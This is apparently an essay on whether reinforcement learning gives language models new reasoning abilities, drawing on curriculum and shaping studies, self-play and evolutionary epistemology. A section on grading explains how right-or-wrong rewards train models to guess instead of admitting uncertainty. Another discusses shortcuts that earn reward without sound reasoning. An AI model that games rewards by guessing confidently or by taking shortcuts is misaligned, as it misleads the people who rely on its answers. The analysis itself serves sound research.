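| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Separate parts and some pairs | Problems with 3–5 parts | Large gain |

Differences in the training problems explain much of the disagreement. Training only on separate skills does not specifically reward a model for combining them, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is why *OMEGA* found so little improvement. The arithmetic of composed steps applies only if the model attempts every step. The main exception is the work of Wang and colleagues, whose models improved on longer problems after training on single operations. Those models may already have been able to work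 through a sequence and lacked only accuracy.

But Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that practising combined problems is not always enough. Their model went directly from separate parts to problems with at least three parts, while Yuan and colleagues began with pairs. If a model hardly ever combines two skills, practice on three or more may produce almost no correct examples to reinforce. Lucky guesses would also have earned some of the rewards. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but it is untested, and the two studies also used models of different sizes.

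Ma and Anand's results are harder to reconcile with the others. They found that a small number of examples the model could not solve by a shortcut helped when shown before reinforcement learning, but ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts did not. This agrees with Abdulsalam and colleagues that earlier training determines what reinforcement learning can build on, but not with their finding that reinforcement learning can then go further.

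The length of training may also matter. The grammar model took about 12,500 iterations to use macro contractions more than single ones. After 1,000, it had only become better at using familiar steps. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. But iterations are not comparable across different models and tasks, and Wang and colleagues needed only 100 training steps to make some long problems solvable. More training is unlikely to help if the practice problems give the model nothing useful to build on.

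Studies also use different problems to test for novelty. The base models that Yue and colleagues studied could already solve many of the test problems within a few hundred attempts, which left little room for training to make new ones solvable. In a single experiment, Yuan and colleagues found that the trained model's lead over the starting model shrank with more attempts on problems with one or two functions, but grew on problems with five, from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. An average over easy and hard problems could have hidden that growth.

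These differences make the two sets of findings more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Reinforcement learning can mostly favour existing solutions on problems that a base model sometimes solves, and also build longer solutions on problems that the model almost never solves. The clearest demonstrations of the second effect use artificial tasks, chosen because they divide neatly into parts. It is less certain how often ordinary reasoning problems break down into a similar series of steps.

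### Solutions to open mathematical problems

An open mathematical problem might be a better test, because a model cannot have copied a whole proof that nobody has published. A long proof is also very hard to guess. If a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, produces a correct proof, that is strong evidence that it can do more than repeat complete solutions it has read.

However, it does not show which stage of training was responsible. When a company does not release the base model, outside researchers cannot test it on the same problem with the same tools and number of attempts. The published proof could be the same whether the base model could already take every step, but not reliably enough to finish, or was practically unable to take one of the steps until reinforcement learning taught it how.

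Mathematicians can examine whether a proof combines known techniques or introduces an unfamiliar one. A new combination would resemble the results with functions and rewrite rules, but the model might have learned to make such combinations in pretraining. An unfamiliar technique would be more surprising, though it could also have been a rare output of the base model. To find out what reinforcement learning added, the company would have to test versions of the model saved before and after that training on the same set of open problems, and report every attempt, including failures.

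## How trainers supply what the model does not yet produce

Whether the models in these experiments learned to combine their skills depended largely on what the researchers had them practise first. This suggests a reply to the availability objection. If the search space is everything a model would produce within the number of attempts that training allows, a trainer can add to it.

### Shaping

The psychologist B. F. Skinner faced the same difficulty when he trained pigeons with food. A trainer can reinforce a response only after it has occurred, so a pigeon that never pecks a particular spot on the wall will never earn food for pecking it. Skinner solved this by rewarding successive approximations, a method psychologists call shaping. The trainer first feeds the pigeon for turning towards the spot, then only for bringing its beak close, and finally only for pecking it.

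Shaping works because learned behaviour still varies. A pigeon that spends its time facing the spot will sometimes lean towards it, which gives the trainer something new to reward. At each stage, the next behaviour must appear among the variations on the current one before the trainer runs out of attempts.

Suppose these are the chances that a single movement will include each behaviour:

| What the pigeon has learned | Turns towards the spot | Brings its beak close | Pecks |
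|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| To turn towards the spot | Usually | 5% | 0.01% |
| To bring its beak close | Usually | Usually | 5% |

Suppose also that one reward is enough to establish a behaviour, and that the trainer watches *N* movements at each stage. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the chances of the next behaviour at the three stages (10, 5 and 5 per cent), the chance of completing all three is

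(1 − (1 − *p*₁)^*N*) × (1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*N*) × (1 − (1 − *p*₃)^*N*).

With 100 movements per stage, this is about 98.8 per cent. If the trainer waited for a peck from the beginning, the chance of seeing one in 300 movements would be only 0.03 per cent. If the trainer left out the middle stage, a pigeon that had learned only to face the spot would have about a 1 per cent chance of pecking it in 100 movements.

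Rewarding simpler functions led digital organisms to EQU in much the same way. A pigeon trainer can see that a movement was nearly right, but a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem marks both a nearly correct solution and a hopeless one as wrong. Engineers have therefore looked for other ways to create intermediate stages.

### Easier problems first

A curriculum is a series of practice problems ordered from easy to hard. No one has to supply the solutions, but solving the easier problems must be a step towards solving the harder ones.

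In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested whether such problems are enough by themselves. Each problem describes a map in which several chains of points lead out from a centre, and the model has to list the chain that ends at a given point. With ten chains of ten points, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never earned a reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning had no successful answers to reinforce.

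Three methods meant for scarce rewards also failed. One of them, VinePPO, credits an individual step if the model succeeds more often when it continues from just after the step than from just before. When every continuation fails, both success rates are zero and no step gets credit. In another method, a second model, the helper, finishes the solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh tried helpers that could solve 65 or 85 per cent of these problems, and at least half of the steps received credit. The model still learned nothing useful, and its answers often broke down into repeated characters. They suspect that the helpers' behaviour was too unlike the model's own. This fits the condition for shaping, since a step from which a skilled helper can finish may not help a learner that can't finish from there.

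The researchers then went back to ordinary reinforcement learning and made half of the practice problems easier, with five chains of five points. The model eventually solved the hard problems too. Nobody had to schedule the easy problems first, because at the start only they produced both right and wrong answers, so only they changed the weights. The step from easy to hard was also small, since a model trained only on the easier problems could already solve about 65 per cent of the hard ones.

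Other easy problems did not help. With two chains of five points, the model often learned to explore two chains and then answer, which is a bad strategy when there are ten chains. With five chains of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections, and on the hard problems it showed no sign of going back to try another chain. Both models earned about half of the possible reward, from the easy half of the problems.

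Practice problems can also be too hard for a model to learn from. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then compared reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised the share solved within 128 attempts (pass@128) for both groups, and the largest gain in these experiments was 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too far beyond what the model had seen in pretraining, or when pretraining had already covered the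 test problems.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on a curriculum of ordinary mathematics problems. At the start of each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts, up to 256, the model needed to solve each practice problem. They chose a range of difficulty that included the unsolved problems and usually enough solvable ones to provide rewards.

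Averaged over the five models and three sets of test problems, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the test sets were AIME competitions with only 30 problems each, so a single problem was worth 3.3 points. The results on the third set, which has 500 problems, are less sensitive to luck:

| Model | Base, pass@256 | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
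|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

On this set, the average gain over the base models was 5.5 points, and more than half of it came from the Llama model. Across all three sets, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed in 256 attempts per problem. They failed only 38 that the base models had solved, so luck does not explain most of the gains.

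Besides ordering the problems, Cai and colleagues trained the student model in each round on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model wrote for problems the student had rarely or never solved. They did not test the curriculum without these solutions, so the improvement could be due to the curriculum, the solutions, or both together.

### Adding successes to the sample

A trainer who has a correct solution can also use part of it as a hint. The model in the earlier example gets each of ten steps right half the time, so it almost never earns a reward on the whole problem. If the trainer supplies the first five steps, the model completes the other five once in 32 attempts, and 22 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain a success. Once training has raised the model's accuracy to 90 per cent on each of those last five steps, the trainer can shorten the hint to four steps, and the model will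 finish the problem about 30 per cent of the time. The trainer can keep shortening the hint until the model needs none, a method that Cai and colleagues describe as a reverse curriculum.

Another option is to show the model solutions to different problems. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two worked examples in front of half of the practice problems at the start of training and gradually reduced this share to zero. The model still had to write the answers that earned rewards, and it got no examples in the final test.

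In one task, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights had to sort words by their character codes. Before training, it succeeded in 1.3 per cent of attempts without examples and 8.7 per cent with them. If all the problems were equally hard, adding examples would raise the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success from about 10 per cent to 52 per cent. The model sorted 53 per cent of the lists correctly after training without examples and 76 per cent after training with them.

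Agashe and colleagues also tried the method on Q, a programming language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code. They started from a model whose pretraining data included Q code but which solved none of the test problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 5.0 per cent, and the version with examples raised it to 26.3 per cent. Examples without reinforcement learning had produced only 0.4 per cent. Both kinds of reinforcement learning gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, which is a form of shaping.

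The method depends on whether the model can use the examples. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the examples improved results on three tasks but worsened them on two, in one case lowering accuracy from 8.7 to 1.7 per cent. Providing examples for too many problems can also lower accuracy. On a pattern-finding task, the model reached 26 per cent accuracy with no examples, 31 per cent when half of the first problems came with examples, and 23 per cent when all of them did.

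The demonstrations can also come from a copy of the same model. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training a base model by reinforcement learning, then using the trained copy to guide a second run from the same base model. For each problem, the new model writes 15 answers alone and one with help. In the helped answer, if the new model picks a fragment to which it assigns more than about 1.65 times the probability that the guide does, the program uses the guide's choice instead. The guide supplied fewer than 4 per cent of the fragments, yet more than 70 per cent of the helped answers were correct. Of the helped answers, training used only the correct ones, and the help stopped after 60 steps.

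On three sets of mathematics problems, the first copy of an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model averaged 45.3 per cent with one attempt and 70.1 per cent with 16. The second copy, guided by the first, did better, at 49.7 and 72.8 per cent, but took two training runs to produce instead of one. According to the paper, the base model already had the capacity to reason well, and experience helped to unlock it. The paper also acknowledges that the quality and variety of the guide limit what the method can achieve.

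### Widening the starting repertoire

All these methods leave the model's pretraining as it is. But two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning, as Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for 250 steps on Countdown, where a problem might be to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60 per cent and Llama at about 30.

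Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in Qwen's and Llama's answers: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. Qwen's scores rose as it began to check its work and change course more often, while Llama rarely did either at any stage.

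To find out whether these habits made the difference, the researchers trained Llama on example solutions that showed them, written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama then did about as well as Qwen. It did equally well when the example solutions showed the habits but were all wrong. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders left its score at 30 to 35 per cent. Llama had lacked a way of searching for solutions, and the trainers could supply one without giving it any correct answers.

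Examples from Countdown might have taught Llama something specific to that game, so the researchers also continued its pretraining on 8.3 million fragments of general mathematical text selected for the same habits. This too brought Llama up to Qwen's level after reinforcement learning, while the same amount of text without the habits did little. A larger Qwen model had rewritten both sets of text in the same format, so Llama can't have improved merely by picking up Qwen's writing style. The experiment is good evidence that the habits were enough to close the gap on Countdown, though other differences between the two models might matter more on other tasks.

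These results suggest another explanation for the improvement Cai and colleagues found. They asked their teacher model to check its work halfway through each solution and to explore at least one alternative. Training on a few dozen such solutions may have taught the models useful habits as well as how to solve particular problems.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much pretraining a model needs in a new setting before reinforcement learning can extend its skills there. They wrote word problems with the same underlying arithmetic in different settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest two-operation problems in the other. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer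 its skills to it. At 1 per cent, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

Some developers add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It uses the same kind of prediction as pretraining but on a narrower selection of text, closer to what the model will practise later. Zhang and colleagues used worked problems with 11 to 14 operations for both mid-training and reinforcement learning, and kept the total amount of computation fixed. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, dividing the computation between the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent. The best results on these problems required using most of the computation for reinforcement learning, while a small share was enough on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

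### Self-play

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the board game Go without examples of human play. It began by playing random moves against itself. Every game had a winner, because White gets 7.5 extra points for moving second and the half point rules out a tie. Two equally bad players each win about half their games, so a group of eight games has a 99 per cent chance of including both wins and losses. This gives a far better training signal than a problem that a language model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

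The signal also stayed useful as the program improved, because its opponent improved too. A player learns little from opponents it always beats or always loses to. Self-play kept the games close, so it provided a curriculum without anyone having to design one.

AlphaGo Zero also used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen by itself. Before each move, it explored about 1,600 possible continuations, using the network to suggest moves and judge positions. Training then made the network more likely to choose the moves the search favoured, and the improved network made the next search better. After three days and nearly five million games, the program won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

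Self-play does not carry over directly to problems with a single right answer. In Go, a slightly better player wins slightly more often, so self-play rewards small improvements. If two copies of a model try to prove a theorem and both fail, neither wins, even if one attempt was closer to a correct proof. A trainer could ask another model to judge which attempt was better, but training would then favour whatever the judge scores highly, even if it is wrong. Rewarding the most common answer would be no safer, since it would reinforce any mistake that most of the attempts share.

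One way round this is to train a system to set problems as well as solve them. Agashe and colleagues mention a system called Absolute Zero, which develops its own curriculum and runs code to validate the tasks and check the answers. For example, a model could write a short program and predict its output, and the system could then run the program to check the prediction. If the problem-setter were rewarded most for problems that the solver gets right about half the time, the difficulty would rise with the solver's ability, as it does in Go. But in Go, beating a strong opponent is the capacity trainers want, whereas getting better at predicting the output of its own programs might not make a model better at proving theorems.

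### Who has to supply the variants

The objector can answer that all these methods support the objection. Reward alone did not teach a model to search ten chains, so Prakash and Buvanesh had to supply easier problems. Cai et al. and Agashe et al. supplied solutions, most of them written by other models, and Gandhi et al. supplied the habits that Llama lacked. In each case, reinforcement learning could select something only after the trainers had made it available.

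The objector is right about reward alone. But the objection is much more serious if whoever supplies the help must already have the missing capacity than if almost anyone could supply it. A demonstration usually comes from a person or model that can already solve the problem, which leaves open how they learned to solve it. To make an easier map problem, though, a trainer only has to choose smaller numbers for the chains and points. The trainers of AlphaGo Zero supplied the rules, a network and a search method, but no strategy or examples of good play.

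Trainers can also automate much of this work. Zhang and colleagues recommend practising on problems that a model fails on the first attempt but solves within many, and repeating the selection as the model improves. A program can select these problems by counting successes, as at the start of each round of Cai and colleagues' curriculum. The guide in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization* came from an earlier run on the same base model, so that method did not need a stronger teacher either. If the model it guided could then guide another copy, the process might continue, but the paper leaves changing guides to future work.

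Counting successes, however, can rank only the problems that already exist. If a model solves some of them 90 per cent of the time and the rest once in a million attempts, no ordering will supply problems of intermediate difficulty. Success rates also don't show which easy problems prepare the model for harder ones. The maps with two chains and the maps with two-point chains were both easy enough to provide rewards, so a program that used only success rates would have had no basis for rejecting either.

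## Whether an available capacity will be the one that training secures

Even if the trainers have chosen good practice problems and a reliable way of thinking is now within a model's reach, training could still produce something else. The reward may favour something other than truth, an unreliable method may earn just as much reward, or a worse method may arise so much more often that it becomes dominant first.

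### Rewards for something other than truth

Stich's example of rats that avoid a taste after an illness comes from experiments by the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues, who gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then enough radiation to make them ill. The rats avoided the flavour after a single episode, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage they had eaten in, or pellets of a distinctive size. If they had eaten two things before falling ill, they were more likely to avoid the unfamiliar one than the more recent one.

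Stich describes the rat as behaving as if it believed that anything with that flavour would make it deathly ill. In the laboratory this belief is false, because the radiation caused the illness. Stich suspects that most illnesses in wild rats come from infections unrelated to distinctive food, so most of these beliefs would be false in the wild too. He had no figures for wild rats, but for his argument it is enough that a biologist would not be surprised to find that most of these beliefs were false.

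Selection can favour a rat that is usually wrong about which foods are poisonous over one that is usually right. Suppose a rat loses 1 unit of fitness when it passes up a harmless food and 50 when it eats a poisonous one, and 10 out of every 100 suspect foods are poisonous. A rat that avoids all 100 is wrong about 90 of them and loses 90 units, while a rat that eats all 100 is wrong about only 10 but loses 500.

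One could reply that the cautious rat has a true belief, namely that the food might be dangerous. A rat that gave each food a 10 per cent chance of being poisonous would also avoid all 100, but could risk eating one when it was starving. So the example shows that a crude aversion can earn nearly the same reward as an accurate estimate of risk, probably with a simpler brain, but not that selection favours false beliefs over accurate estimates. Stich answers the worry that an aversion isn't a belief by saying that selection could produce inferences with the same pattern, which are usually wrong but right when it matters most.

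In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga claims that false beliefs can be as useful as true ones. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who runs away from a tiger. Paul might believe the tiger is dangerous and want to live. But he might also want to pet the tiger and believe that running away is the best way to do so, or he might mistake the tiger for the starting signal of a race he wants to win. Behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs, so many false beliefs can lead to the same useful action when paired with the right desire.

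The story about Paul contributes less to Plantinga's conclusion than one might expect. He takes naturalism to include materialism, on which a belief is a structure in the brain, and asks whether the content of the belief (what it is about) has any effect on behaviour. He puts the chance that it does at 0.3. In that case, he allows a probability of 0.9 that the creature's ways of forming beliefs are reliable. If content has no effect, he puts the probability at 0.2. The overall figure is

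0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

Plantinga says these are only vague estimates, and that the real values may be impossible to judge. But most of the doubt comes from the 0.7 chance that content does not affect behaviour. If the chance that it does were 0.9, the same formula would give 0.83, even with Paul's strange beliefs taken into account.

According to Cross's *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*, Plantinga accepts that knowing how to find food and escape predators is in fact adaptive, but claims that if materialism were true, natural selection could not filter out false beliefs. Plantinga concludes that nobody can rationally believe both naturalism and evolution, not that human minds are unreliable. Cross expects the dispute to last because it depends on other unsettled questions in philosophy, including what gives a belief its content.

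Boudry and Vlerick think Plantinga separates content from behaviour in a way that makes no sense. If a brain state, together with thirst, regularly sends an animal five miles south, that is a good reason to think the state means there is water to the south. Plantinga treats the content as a label that one could swap without changing anything else. Boudry and Vlerick compare this to switching the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator. The calculator still works, but only because the key that now reads "4" still enters a 3.

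They also accept that many organisms, such as bacteria, survive without beliefs. But this does not show that an animal that relies on beliefs can do well with false ones, just as the survival of wingless animals does not show that a bird can do well with bad wings.

Paul's beliefs also look less useful when he has to act on them more than once. If he thinks running away is the best way to pet an animal, he will run from every harmless animal he wants to touch. Plantinga answers that a false belief could be systematic, like the belief in witch-trees. But if Paul took every plant and animal for a witch, he would still have to believe that the striped witch is dangerous and that the witch with the red berries is good to eat, so the part of each belief that guides his behaviour would be true.

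Boudry and Vlerick report that directly useful false beliefs have proved hard to find. They quote Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett's view that survival's "exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances". They allow for exceptions where one kind of error does much more harm than another, as with Garcia's rats, and where a quick rule of thumb saves effort. This is a good reason to expect roughly true beliefs about things like predators, where mistakes are harmful and frequent, but it is not a guarantee, and Boudry and Vlerick don't claim one.

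### How grading can reward guesses

The trainers of a language model choose its reward, so one can check whether that reward favours truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it often favours guessing. If a model does not know someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They prove that when a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten popular evaluations they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

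Some of the missing knowledge is unavailable to the model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts one-off details with recurring regularities such as grammar, which pretraining can teach without the same errors. Its theory predicts that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, a base model will make up at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The model can still say that it doesn't know a birthday, but ordinary grading does not reward that response.

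OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although only about a quarter of the answers it gave were correct, compared with nearly half of the newer model's.

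Those two models differ in many ways besides how often they guess. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested the effect of the reward more directly by training the same model in different ways. The model was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and these are its results on a set of factual questions called CRAG, without access to any documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
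|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Imitating correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| Reward of 1 if right, −1 otherwise | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Reward of 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The two-way reward in the third row gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. Training on a group of samples with no right answer therefore doesn't favor abstaining. In a group with a right answer, training makes that answer more common and abstentions rarer. Over many groups, abstaining disappears because only a guess can earn the higher score.

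Before this training, the model seems to have had some ability to recognise what it did not know. When Wei and colleagues took the most common of several sampled responses, using more samples led to fewer wrong answers and more abstentions. Training with the two-way reward weakened this ability. Training the model to imitate correct answers avoids the problem that it may never produce one, but this also taught it always to give an answer.

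The obvious reply is that trainers can change the reward. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a mistake costs 9 points, so it pays to answer only if the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

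The three-way reward in the last row of the table corresponds to a threshold of one half. An abstention scores 0, which is above the average whenever a group contains more wrong answers than right ones, so GRPO then reinforces abstaining. This reward greatly reduced the share of wrong answers and slightly reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell more for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, from 30.6 to 24.9 per cent, while its share of wrong answers fell from 48.1 to 8.7 per cent, so it must have abstained on some questions it could have answered.

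A badly chosen reward for abstaining can also stop a model from learning. According to *KARL* (2026), the groups that influence abstention early in training mostly contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and every such group makes abstaining more common. A model can then abstain so often that its accuracy stops improving or falls. If it abstains every time, it produces no right answers to reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results with a moderate reward for abstaining. Wrong answers became significantly less common without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

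Trainers can largely correct a reward that favours guessing once they know about it, which natural selection could not do for Garcia's rats. But no single penalty for wrong answers is right for every use. A wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than one about a film, and the penalty has to depend on the harm, just as the rat's best policy depends on how poisonous the food is.

### Different methods with the same reward

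Even a reward that depends only on truth cannot distinguish two methods that give the same answers during training. Suppose engineers train a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The network could label every photograph correctly by using only the ground or by recognising the animals, but only the second method would identify a cow on a beach. Researchers call the first method a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the training examples but fails in other conditions where people want to use the network.

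When a shortcut and a better method are both available, a network may learn the shortcut because it is easier to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues (2023) separately varied how well each of two features predicted the right answer and how easily a network could extract it. They call ease of extraction "availability", though both features are available in Fitelson and Sober's sense. Networks with a hidden layer often relied too much on the easier feature, even when the other was a better predictor. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, were much less biased.

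A small linear example shows both how the bias arises and how more training can remove it. Suppose the right answer is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The network receives two numbers, one for the animal and one for the ground, and adds them up with adjustable weights:

output = *w*₁ × animal + *w*₂ × ground.

The animal signal is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel. The ground signal is stronger, at +3 for grass and −3 for sand, but one cow in ten stands on sand and one camel in ten on grass. Both weights start at 0, the error is half the squared difference from the right answer, and the step size is 0.1.

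After the first step of gradient descent, the weight on the animal is 0.1 and the weight on the ground is 0.24. For a cow on sand, the output is 0.1 − 0.72, which is negative, so the network calls it a camel. The ground predicts the answer less well than the animal does, but its stronger signal gives it a steeper slope. The network gets the cow right only from the 16th step onward. If training continues, the weight on the ground approaches 0 and the weight on the animal approaches 1.

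In this example the network eventually relies on the better predictor, the animal, because the exceptions keep producing errors until it stops using the ground. This is the best reply to worries about shortcuts, but it requires exceptions in the training examples. If every cow stood on grass, the same network would end with weights of 0.1 on the animal and 0.3 on the ground, have no error left to correct, and classify any cow on sand as a camel. A larger network might also memorise a few exceptions and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

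Language models can learn shortcuts too, as Prakash and Buvanesh's model did when it was trained on maps with two-point chains. Training that checks only the final answer can also reward invalid steps that happen to produce the correct answer.

The same difficulty can arise without an obvious shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on ordinary test examples. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points and other random choices during training. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs that the researchers had altered, for example by pixelating them. The researchers could not tell from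 accuracy on ordinary photographs which classifier would do best on the altered ones.

Engineers can reduce the number of equally rewarded methods by adding examples on which those methods disagree, such as cows on beaches. They can also train several networks and keep the one that does best on a harder test. Both remedies work well for differences the engineers have thought of. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing networks for the specific properties a practical use requires, since good average performance does not ensure them.

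### When the most frequent variant wins

The better method may earn more reward and still lose because it arises too rarely. Schaper and Louis (2014) studied this problem in *The Arrival of the Frequent* by simulating the evolution of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA that folds into different shapes. Some shapes can be formed by vastly more sequences than others, so random mutations produce them far more often. A population can therefore settle on a common shape even when a rarer one would have been fitter.

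Suppose a mutation called X gives an animal a 1 per cent advantage, while another called Y gives it a 2 per cent advantage. A new mutation usually dies out by bad luck while only a few animals have it. In a large population, the chance that it survives and spreads is about twice its advantage, so 2 per cent for X and 4 per cent for Y. If X arises once every generation and Y once every 1,000 generations, then

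- a successful X arises about once every 1/0.02 = 50 generations;
- a successful Y arises about once every 1,000/0.04 = 25,000 generations.

Y is the better mutation, but the chance that it starts to spread before X does is only about one in 500.

Y can still replace X once the whole population has X, but an animal with Y instead is then only about 1 per cent fitter than the rest. Its chance of spreading falls to 2 per cent, and the average wait rises to 50,000 generations. These figures assume that Y arises as often in animals that have X as it did before. If changing from X to Y requires several mutations, and the animals in between are less fit, the population could keep X indefinitely. Cumulative selection can therefore make a better variant either easier or harder to reach.

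Reinforcement learning can also leave a more accurate method rare if the model first improves at a common one. Suppose a language model uses method X in 20 per cent of its answers and method Y in 0.1 per cent, and that X is right 60 per cent of the time and Y 95 per cent. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of Y to X grows in proportion to e^((0.95 − 0.6)*t*), where *t* measures the amount of training. Y starts out 200 times rarer and catches up when *t* is about 15. But training also makes the model better at X. If X becomes right 95 per cent of the time before Y catches up, Y no longer earns more reward and remains rarer than X. This would matter if Y were more reliable on problems outside the training set.

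Neural networks also supply some functions more often than others before any training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) gave networks random weights and recorded the function each one computed. Simple functions (those with a short description) appeared far more often than complicated ones.

A single unit is enough to show the effect. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when

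*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > 0,

and 0 otherwise. If *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ all come at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, about 55 per cent of units ignore their inputs and always give the same output. Only 1.5 per cent compute AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. None of them compute XOR, because no setting of the three numbers does.

Now suppose an engineer wants AND but provides only two examples: the output should be 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when both are 1. Four of the functions that the unit can compute get full marks:

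| What the unit computes | Share of all random units | Share of units with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first input | 4.8% | 31.5% |
| Copy of the second input | 4.8% | 31.5% |
| OR | 4.2% | 27.4% |
| AND | 1.5% | 9.6% |

If the engineer draws units at random and keeps the first one with full marks, that unit will compute AND less than one time in ten. AND is expressible, the engineer can easily reach it, and no other function gets a higher reward. The engineer usually ends up with a different function because units that compute the alternatives are more common.

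Gradient descent does not draw networks at random, so these percentages do not apply directly to ordinary training. A bias towards simple functions can also help a great deal, because many real regularities are simple. Valle-Pérez and colleagues use the bias to explain why large networks often do well on new examples even though they could have memorised the training examples. But the bias favours a simple shortcut just as much as a simple truth, and looking at the ground may well be simpler than recognising a cow.

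### What a guarantee would require

The engineer in the last example can make sure of getting AND by providing all four combinations of inputs as examples. The search then takes about 68 draws on average instead of about 7, but no other function gets full marks. For training to guarantee a reliable way of thinking in general, four conditions would have to hold:

- The capacity is expressible.
- It is reachable by the training procedure in use.
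- The reward favours it over its rivals by enough to overcome their head start, including any rivals that are simpler or more common.
- The reward does this across the conditions in which people will use the system.

An argument from the usefulness of true beliefs addresses only part of the third condition. It gives a reason to think that a reliable method would do better in training than an unreliable one, but no reason to think that the difference would be large enough for training to select the reliable method, or that a shortcut would not do equally well.

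The fourth condition is hard to meet because people use their ways of thinking in new situations. Stich's example is judging causes by resemblance, so that a great event seems to need a great cause. This habit may have worked well enough for our hunter-gatherer ancestors, but it is a poor way to investigate cancer or a nuclear reactor accident. Selection could not have corrected it for problems that did not yet exist.

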